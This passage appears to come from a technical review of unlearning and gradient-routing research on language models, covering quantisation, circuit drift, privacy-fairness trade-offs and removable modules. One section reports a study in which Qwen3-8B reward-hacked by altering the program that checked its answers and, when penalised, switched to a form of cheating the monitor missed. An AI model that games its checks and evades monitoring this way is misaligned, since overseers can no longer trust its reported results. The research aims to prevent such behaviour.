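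Developers often compress a model before releasing it by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the original weight has to move to one of the nearest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a simple version of the calculation. (A different Zhang led *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.) For a block of weights stored with N bits,

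step = (largest absolute weight) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

stored weight = step × round(weight / step)

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8, and unlearning lowers another weight from 0.32 to 0.31.

| Storage | Step | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | – | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 8 bits | 0.00625 | 0.31875 | 0.3125 |
| 4 bits | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At 4 bits the change disappears, although a change this small can survive if the weight is near a rounding boundary. For example, a weight that moves from 0.351 to 0.341 is stored as 0.3 instead of 0.4. On average, a change of one-tenth of a step alters the stored value of about one weight in ten. Unlearning usually makes much smaller changes than that. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 99.9% of weights kept the same 4-bit value after standard unlearning.

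Zhang and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models trained with the methods that also protected other knowledge retained on average 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation. In one case, gradient ascent with a penalty on the retain set lowered a model's score for reciting the novels from 99.8 to 13.0. The score was 12.4 when the weights were stored with 8 bits, but rose to 75.6 with 4 bits. The 4-bit model's score on retain-set questions also rose, from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the original model's 50.5 at 4 bits, so quantisation had reversed much of the damage to other knowledge as well as the forgetting.

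To make the changes large enough to survive quantisation, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and trained only the modules with the largest forget-set gradients. With the same objective, the recitation score was 16.6 at full precision and 16.4 at 4 bits. The fix worked much less well on questions about the novels. In one NPO variant, the 4-bit model scored 36.9 on these questions, almost the same as the original model at 4 bits (36.8). In another combination, the model's scores on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge fell to almost zero.

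### Can localisation make the changes large enough?

Training fewer weights lets each one change more for the same total damage to other knowledge. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how much this helps. If the retain loss may rise only by a fixed amount, and the change is spread evenly, then

largest change per weight ∝ 1 / √(number of weights trained)

Their estimate of the limit is 0.0000022 when all 8 billion weights of Llama-3.1-8B are trained. The smallest gap between values in the 4-bit format they used is about 0.00084, or 380 times larger. Training only 3.2% of the weights raises the limit by a factor of √(1/0.032), or about 5.6, but the limit is still nearly 70 times too small. To raise it enough through localisation alone, a developer would have to train fewer than 0.001% of the weights.

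Their method, MANSU, therefore enlarges the changes after training:

1. Use attribution to find the ten MLP layers that contribute most to the answers in the forget set.
2. Train weights in those layers to forget, but freeze the 1% that matter most to the retain set.
3. Increase every change smaller than 0.00084 to that size, keeping its direction.

The last step does not guarantee that the edit survives quantisation in every weight, though Sadhu and colleagues describe it as a guarantee. The format's 16 values are unevenly spaced, so a change equal to the smallest gap may not be enough to cross a wider one.

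The table shows their results for Llama on hazardous biology questions from WMDP.

| Method | Biology, full precision | Biology, 4 bits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | Not reported | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent, all weights | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Gradient ascent, layers 14 to 16 | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

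Quantisation restored far less forgotten knowledge here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The largest recovery was 13.3 percentage points, for SimNPO on cybersecurity questions in Qwen3-8B. NPO came close to MANSU on biology questions in Llama, which doesn't fit the claim that earlier methods either barely change the model or have their forgetting undone by quantisation. MANSU's further drop at 4 bits may be ordinary damage from quantisation. Sadhu and colleagues could have checked this by quantising the original model.

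They compared the chosen parts with a random selection of the same size. The random selection left biology accuracy at 50.0% and lowered MMLU to 47.0%, so it did worse on both. This suggests that location mattered, in contrast to Lee and colleagues' results with planted knowledge, but it rests on a single random selection. Leaving out the enlargement step lowered MMLU from 57.3% to 47.1%. It is hard to see why smaller changes to the same weights would do more damage, which raises doubts about how consistent the runs were.

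To distinguish erasure from suppression, Sadhu and colleagues repeat the attribution after unlearning and add up how much the scores of the original connections have changed:

divergence = (sum of absolute changes in score) / (sum of absolute original scores)

If two connections score 3 and 1 before unlearning and 0.5 each afterwards, the divergence is (2.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. MANSU's divergence was 1.14 on the biology questions, compared with 0.74 for the random selection. A method that redirects activations instead of removing knowledge scored 0.04. But SimNPO scored 1.43 while ruining the model's general knowledge, so a high value can also indicate widespread damage. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also measure changes outside the selected parts.

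Quantisation remains a problem for many unlearning methods, according to *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026). More generally, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that an edit may not cover every form an input can take.

### How a model's circuits move during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change which components a task depends on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked this in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. (Several of the studies above have first authors called Chen, and this is yet another.) They looked for circuits, which are sets of connected components that together produce most of a model's behaviour on a task. A component here is one weight matrix in an attention head or MLP layer. They used three measures:

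- **Circuit distance** adds up how much the causal effect of each connection has changed. If three connections have effects of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and later 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the distance is 0.4 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.7, before an adjustment that makes tasks comparable.
- **Circuit stability** is the rank correlation between circuits found with two random samples of the task's data. A high value means that the search gives nearly the same circuit each time.
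- **Circuit conflict** measures interference between two tasks. It expresses both circuits as logical conditions, such as "component 1 or component 2 must be active", and finds the smallest set of conditions that can't all be true. Simply counting shared components would be misleading, because some may only be backups for others.

The researchers fine-tuned all the weights for one task while training the model to keep its performance on another. The table shows Mistral's results for two tasks that depend mostly on attention and two sets of factual questions. Distances are in units of 0.00001.

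| Task | Distance, attention | Distance, MLP | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Facts from FEVER | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Facts from zsRE | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Attention circuits moved two to three times as far as MLP circuits and were less stable. Part of the difference in distance may arise because the measure is a sum over connections, and these models have many more attention matrices than MLP matrices. In one exception, a task about choosing the right pronoun for a name, MLP circuits moved slightly further. Both kinds moved even when the researchers used only examples the model had already answered correctly.

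This is a problem for any method that searches first and trains afterwards. The search finds the components that matter before training, and the mask then freezes others that might have become important during it. In an arithmetic task, training 800 components chosen by circuit search gave higher accuracy than training the whole model, but training 800 random ones worked about as well. The benefit seems to come from training fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones. The chosen components did slightly better than random ones only when at least 3,000 were trained, nearly 80% of the total.

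Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole model, found its new circuit, then went back to the original model and trained only the components in that circuit. A developer couldn't use this approach in practice, but it substantially improved accuracy on the arithmetic task. This supports their explanation, although they would need to repeat the experiment on other tasks.

### Why old maps seem to work for facts

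Although a map goes out of date easily, localised updates often beat random ones in studies of factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues argue that this is because facts depend mostly on MLP layers, whose circuits change less, so a map made before training is still roughly right afterwards.

Their test gives this only weak support. They made Mistral forget hazardous biology, which depends mostly on MLP layers, and the ability to continue repeated patterns, which depends mostly on attention. For biology, the share of wrong answers was 73.6% with the chosen components and 71.6% with random ones. For patterns, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. The difference for biology is only two percentage points, and both error rates for patterns were so close to 100% that a better choice of components could hardly have shown an advantage. Lee and colleagues' oracle experiment also suggests that a stable map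 is not enough to make localisation useful.

A developer who fine-tunes a model after mapping its neurons should repeat the search, or at least check the old map against random neurons. This may matter most for security. Qi and colleagues found that many of the weights most important for safety in dense models are in the attention value matrices, so a map of those weights could become outdated quickly. Behrouzi and colleagues successfully reused old maps on fine-tuned models, but those maps covered only MLP neurons, and the researchers didn't test random neurons for comparison.

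### When training for privacy harms fairness

Further training can also damage a behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3 8B to be more helpful made it worse at protecting private information, but its general abilities largely held up, so a test of general knowledge would have missed the problem. In the original model, a preference for the response that protected privacy emerged only in the last layers, and fine-tuning weakened this preference.

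Improving one protective behaviour can also worsen another. *The Tug of War Within* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024; a different Qian led *Storage Is Not Strategy*) found that fine-tuning models on a few thousand examples of good privacy behaviour made them handle fairness worse. It used a judge model to measure the share of sensitive requests that a model handled appropriately. For privacy, this usually means refusing to disclose personal information, and for fairness it means avoiding discriminatory content. These measures are broader than tests for memorised phone numbers or for a preference between "he" and "she".

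Adding an equal number of fairness examples to the training data didn't solve the problem. The table compares this mixed fine-tuning with SPIN, the researchers' own method, which needs no training.

| Model | Fairness: original | Fine-tuned | SPIN | Privacy: original | Fine-tuned | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 66.8% | 54.2% | 75.0% | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3% | 55.7% | 63.4% | 66.4% | 77.9% | 71.5% |
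| Vicuna-7B | 55.0% | 40.5% | 57.8% | 37.6% | 53.0% | 44.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 73.9% | 54.8% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 67.6% | 84.3% |

Fairness fell in all four models. Privacy improved in three of them but fell in Llama 2, so at least some of the harm may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from a conflict between privacy and fairness.

Qian and colleagues attribute the conflict to "coupled neurons", their term for single weights that matter to both privacy and fairness. Suppose raising a weight by 0.1 lowers the privacy loss by 0.3 and raises the fairness loss by 0.2. Training on both losses would raise the weight, because their sum falls by 0.1, even though fairness would get worse.

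SPIN ranks every weight by |weight × gradient|, once on fairness examples and once on privacy examples. It then zeroes the weights near the top of both rankings, except those important for general abilities. This improved fairness and privacy in every model, though it raised privacy less than fine-tuning did in Mistral and Vicuna. Zeroing random weights didn't reliably improve both. In Qwen2, selecting more than about one weight in a million from each ranking began to lower fairness, privacy and general ability. Zeroing weights only in attention layers had almost no effect, so the relevant weights seem to be mainly in the MLP layers.

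The results show that zeroing these weights can improve both behaviours, but not that the same weights cause the conflict during fine-tuning. To test that, researchers could freeze the coupled weights, fine-tune the model for privacy, and see whether fairness still falls. It's also unclear why zeroing weights that matter for good responses improves them. The score doesn't measure whether a weight helps or harms, so SPIN may be removing weights that push the model towards bad responses.

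Some of the improvement may come from more frequent refusals. Models edited with SPIN used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often. Their scores on nine general benchmarks hardly changed, but those benchmarks wouldn't show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

Later evidence on this conflict is scarce. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) reports that debiasing affected the privacy behaviour of two models, and links this to 52 MLP neurons in the first and 82 in the second. In the first model, using NPO to protect privacy also affected bias, which the study links to 30 neurons. Nine of those 30 neurons, all in the model's first five layers, are also among the 52. That is far more overlap than chance would produce and fits the idea of coupled neurons, but the shared neurons could also be general ones, like the early-layer neurons whose removal ruined Llama's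 arithmetic.

### Editing one model for several purposes

Very few studies edit one model's weights to change two or more of security, privacy and fairness, and then measure all of them. Most studies check a few general abilities, which is how Sun and colleagues found that security edits had reduced their models' coding ability. Studies rarely check whether a model that gets better at refusing harmful requests also becomes more biased.

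*MASteer* (2025) adjusts activations while the model runs instead of editing weights. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's fairness score on BBQ from 59.8 to 66.5, and its score for resisting harmful prompts on the SafeEdit benchmark from 43.9 to 53.1. It reports each adjustment's effect only on its own target and on general ability, so the results don't show whether the fairness adjustment weakened safety.

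*A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) tested combinations of methods that need no training, and none of the combinations improved safety and truthfulness and reduced bias without side effects. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, similarly reports that methods that improved either fairness or explainability didn't reliably improve the other.

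These results make conflicts between localised edits plausible, but they don't show how common or severe they are. To find out, researchers could apply a refusal edit, a privacy edit and a debiasing edit to the same model in different orders, and measure all three behaviours after each edit. They would also need to repeat the sequence on randomly chosen weights, because a later edit might undo an earlier one whichever weights are edited.

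## Can training decide in advance where knowledge is stored?

A developer who controls the training run may not need to search for unwanted knowledge afterwards. They can reserve some of the model's parameters for a subject before training starts, direct what the model learns about that subject into those parameters, and delete them at the end. LACUNA used masked training in a similar way, but to plant personal details for a test rather than to remove knowledge.

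The main alternative is data filtering, which leaves texts on the subject out of the training data. Filtering works well if the developer can recognise those texts, but this is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology texts but is right about only 44% of the texts it flags. Using it would discard more than 8% of the training data.

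### Routing the gradients

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique in three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch, using all the neurons to make every prediction. When a text has a label marking it as unwanted, block or weaken the gradients that would update the original neurons in those layers, so that mainly the new neurons learn from it. Other texts update everything as usual.
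3. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons, then fine-tune briefly on ordinary text to repair the damage.

A toy model with two blocks shows which weights each training text changes. One block has a general weight, a, and the other has a removable weight, b. The model outputs a + b, and the correct output for a certain fact about viruses is 1. Both weights start at 0. Without a mask, each training step adds half of the remaining error to each weight.

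| Text about the fact | Error | Change to a | Change to b | Result (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| Labelled | 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | (0, 0.75) |
| Unlabelled | 0.25 | +0.125 | +0.125 | (0.125, 0.875) |

Deleting b leaves an output of 0.125, so the model has lost most of the fact even though the developer missed one text. Filtering would have meant discarding the two labelled texts and training a one-block model on the third, which would raise a to 0.5. More unlabelled texts would push a towards 1 in the filtered model but would not change the routed model, because its error is already zero.

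Cloud and colleagues found the same pattern in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When some of these stories had no label, routing removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, even after they retrained the model on 64 of the stories. When every story had a label, filtering was the best method for preventing retraining from restoring the knowledge. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

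Removal was less selective in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The removal looked selective only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on web text. After they then retrained it on two virology texts, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text.

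### Selective gradient masking compared with filtering

Cloud and colleagues block gradients at the activations, which also disturbs the learning signal for earlier layers. Shilov and colleagues developed a variant, selective gradient masking (SGTM), that calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those of the general weights to zero. SGTM also switches off the reserved weights for some ordinary texts, so that the model learns to work without those weights.

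| Training text | Reserved weights | General weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Learn | Stay fixed |
| Labelled as ordinary | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

In one experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its Spanish. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each block for Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, about 144 million tokens of it could update the general weights. After the researchers deleted the reserved parameters, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the 144 million. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The method slowed the learning of English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the finished model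 was about as good at English as a model trained on filtered data was 80% of the way through training.

A test on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia was more realistic, because the labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model, and its performance on the related subjects was between theirs. But its general knowledge was slightly worse than the unfiltered model's, as if it had been trained with about 5% less computation. The filtered models had better general knowledge than the unfiltered model because they spent the whole training run on other subjects.

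The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it was as good at biology as the unfiltered model. One of these models had been treated with RMU, the unlearning objective that pushes activations in a random direction.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
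| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM's small lead over the weak filter may only reflect the SGTM model's weaker general knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues started from an earlier checkpoint of the weakly filtered model, which matched the SGTM model's general performance, the two relearned at about the same pace in the later stages. SGTM is still about as durable as filtering and far more durable than RMU. These models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities, so the results measure only how well the models predict text.

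### Why would unlabelled text use the reserved weights?

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Training on labelled texts creates features in the reserved weights, and those features also help predict unlabelled texts on the same subject. This reduces the error, so the general weights have less to learn, as in the third step of the toy example. A neuron's value vector also receives a larger gradient when the neuron is more active. If the reserved neurons respond strongly to virology, they may take a larger share of the remaining learning.

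The effect seems to extend to related content. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream, that entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". In the virology experiment, excluding the 20 routed words and fragments from the measurement barely changed the result. DEMix, a comparison method that uses separate modules for forget and retain text, failed whenever some labels were missing. This fits the explanation, because DEMix's forget module isn't used to predict unlabelled text and so can't reduce the error.

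Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each text would update the weights with the masks turned off. Spanish text produced much larger updates to the reserved weights than English text did. But both languages produced updates of similar size to the general weights, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage unless the direction of the updates also matters. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) didn't find a strong separation in exploratory experiments. The evidence that the method tolerates missing labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it does.

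### Isolating individual passages and articles

Reserving weights for a subject doesn't help with passages that the model memorises because they appear many times in the training data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first tried masking gradients so that repeated passages updated one set of neurons and all other text updated another. The general neurons learned more slowly because they weren't updated on the repeated passages, which also contain useful information about language. They also came to depend on the memorisation neurons, which were active throughout training, so deleting those neurons damaged the model.

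Their solution, memorisation sinks, controls which neurons are active instead of masking gradients. Some neurons are active for every text, and each passage also activates its own fixed selection from a pool of sink neurons. Training on other texts keeps overwriting what the shared neurons memorise about a passage. The passage's sinks are inactive for most other texts, so they keep the details, and training puts less pressure on the shared neurons to relearn them.

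The researchers tested this in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, using repeated children's stories mixed into web text. Removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between the models' loss on memorised and new stories. The models predicted new stories at least as well as models that had seen each story only once. In smaller experiments, the method still worked when 10% of repetitions activated the wrong sinks, but became much less effective at 50%. Closing half the gap would be poor protection for a phone number, and the researchers didn't test whether an attacker could extract the passages.

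Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, applied the idea to about 6 million Wikipedia articles in a 1-billion-parameter model. Each article's title determines which 100 of 8,000 sink neurons it activates, so two articles share 1.25 of them on average. To make the model forget an article, the researchers activated the sinks of the most similar other article instead. The model then lost facts found only in the removed article and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. It matched an ordinary model on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% to the ordinary model's 55.5%.

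In a separate model, sinks isolated the Harry Potter books. With those sinks turned off, the model fine-tuned on some passages relearned the books no faster than one that had never seen them. After unlearning with NPO, by contrast, the same fine-tuning brought the knowledge back within ten steps.

However, these tests left the sink weights in place. Anyone with the weights and the rule for choosing sinks could turn the right ones back on. Ghosal and colleagues say that a developer could zero them permanently, but about 75,000 articles share each neuron, and zeroing the sinks of 80 articles would disable about 63% of the pool. Preserving shared facts is also a problem for privacy. If Dana Whitlock's address appeared in several articles, removing one article would probably leave the address in the model.

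### Removable modules in larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM, a method that adds a small MLP module for each restricted subject. A developer could leave the virology module on for an approved laboratory and turn it off for everyone else. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on each subject always updated that subject's module and updated the shared weights about half the time.

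Roland and colleagues score models relative to ordinary training, so a score of 0.6 means that a model predicts text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. With complete labels, GRAM's scores on both restricted and permitted subjects were close to those of filtering, and it resisted a small amount of fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. GRAM also needed only one training run, compared with five to produce five differently filtered models. But training a model without the restricted subjects and then adding a LoRA module for each one worked about as well as GRAM.

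GRAM's advantage appeared when half the training data had no labels. It scored 0.60 on restricted subjects, lower than the 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its modules also worked together better than the LoRA modules, which interfered with each other when several were on at once.

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every model size tested, although each result for models with 2 billion or more parameters comes from a single run. Nobody has shown that the separation remains after the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

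### Can existing models benefit?

A gradient mask controls only new learning, so it does little for a model that has already learned virology in its general weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge in a trained mixture-of-experts model into experts that a developer could delete. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after those experts were deleted. The full method needed further training to remove the knowledge from the original experts, so it has to solve much of the same problem as ordinary unlearning.

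Routing can benefit an existing model if the unwanted behaviour hasn't developed yet. Ward and colleagues used it to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by cheating. They froze Qwen3-8B, added two sets of neurons, and trained the expanded model on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by changing the program that checked its answer. A monitor caught only one of three kinds of cheating. When the researchers penalised the cheating it caught, the model learned to cheat in another way, which it did on about 26% of attempts.

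With routing, attempts flagged by the monitor updated only the removable neurons. After those neurons were deleted, all kinds of cheating fell to almost zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Deleting the same neurons after training without routing left cheating at about 22%, so the reduction depended on routing. But useful skills can also end up in the removable neurons, and the method often led to worse performance on the intended task than penalising cheating did.

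### Security, privacy and fairness

In security studies, researchers have used routing to isolate knowledge of virology and cybersecurity, but not to teach refusal or secure coding. The privacy experiments isolated stories, encyclopedia articles and novels rather than real personal records. Developers must also decide before training what might later need removing. Treating each document as a separate unit avoids having to predict which ones, but an erasure request may concern a person who appears in hundreds of documents.

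None of these studies tried to isolate social bias, which would be harder to label. A stereotype comes from patterns across many sentences, so there may be no single text to flag, whereas a monitor can flag a single attempt at cheating and a classifier can flag an article about viruses. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried to replace labels with directions in the model's activations, but the approach didn't work in realistic settings.

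If all text about gender is routed to removable weights, deleting those weights could also remove knowledge the model needs. *GKnow* (2026) found that the circuits for gender stereotypes overlap with those for facts about gender. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied how much biology overlapped with other subjects in the model by using SGTM for different fractions of training. It linked greater overlap to more collateral damage from later unlearning. The same may hold for gender.
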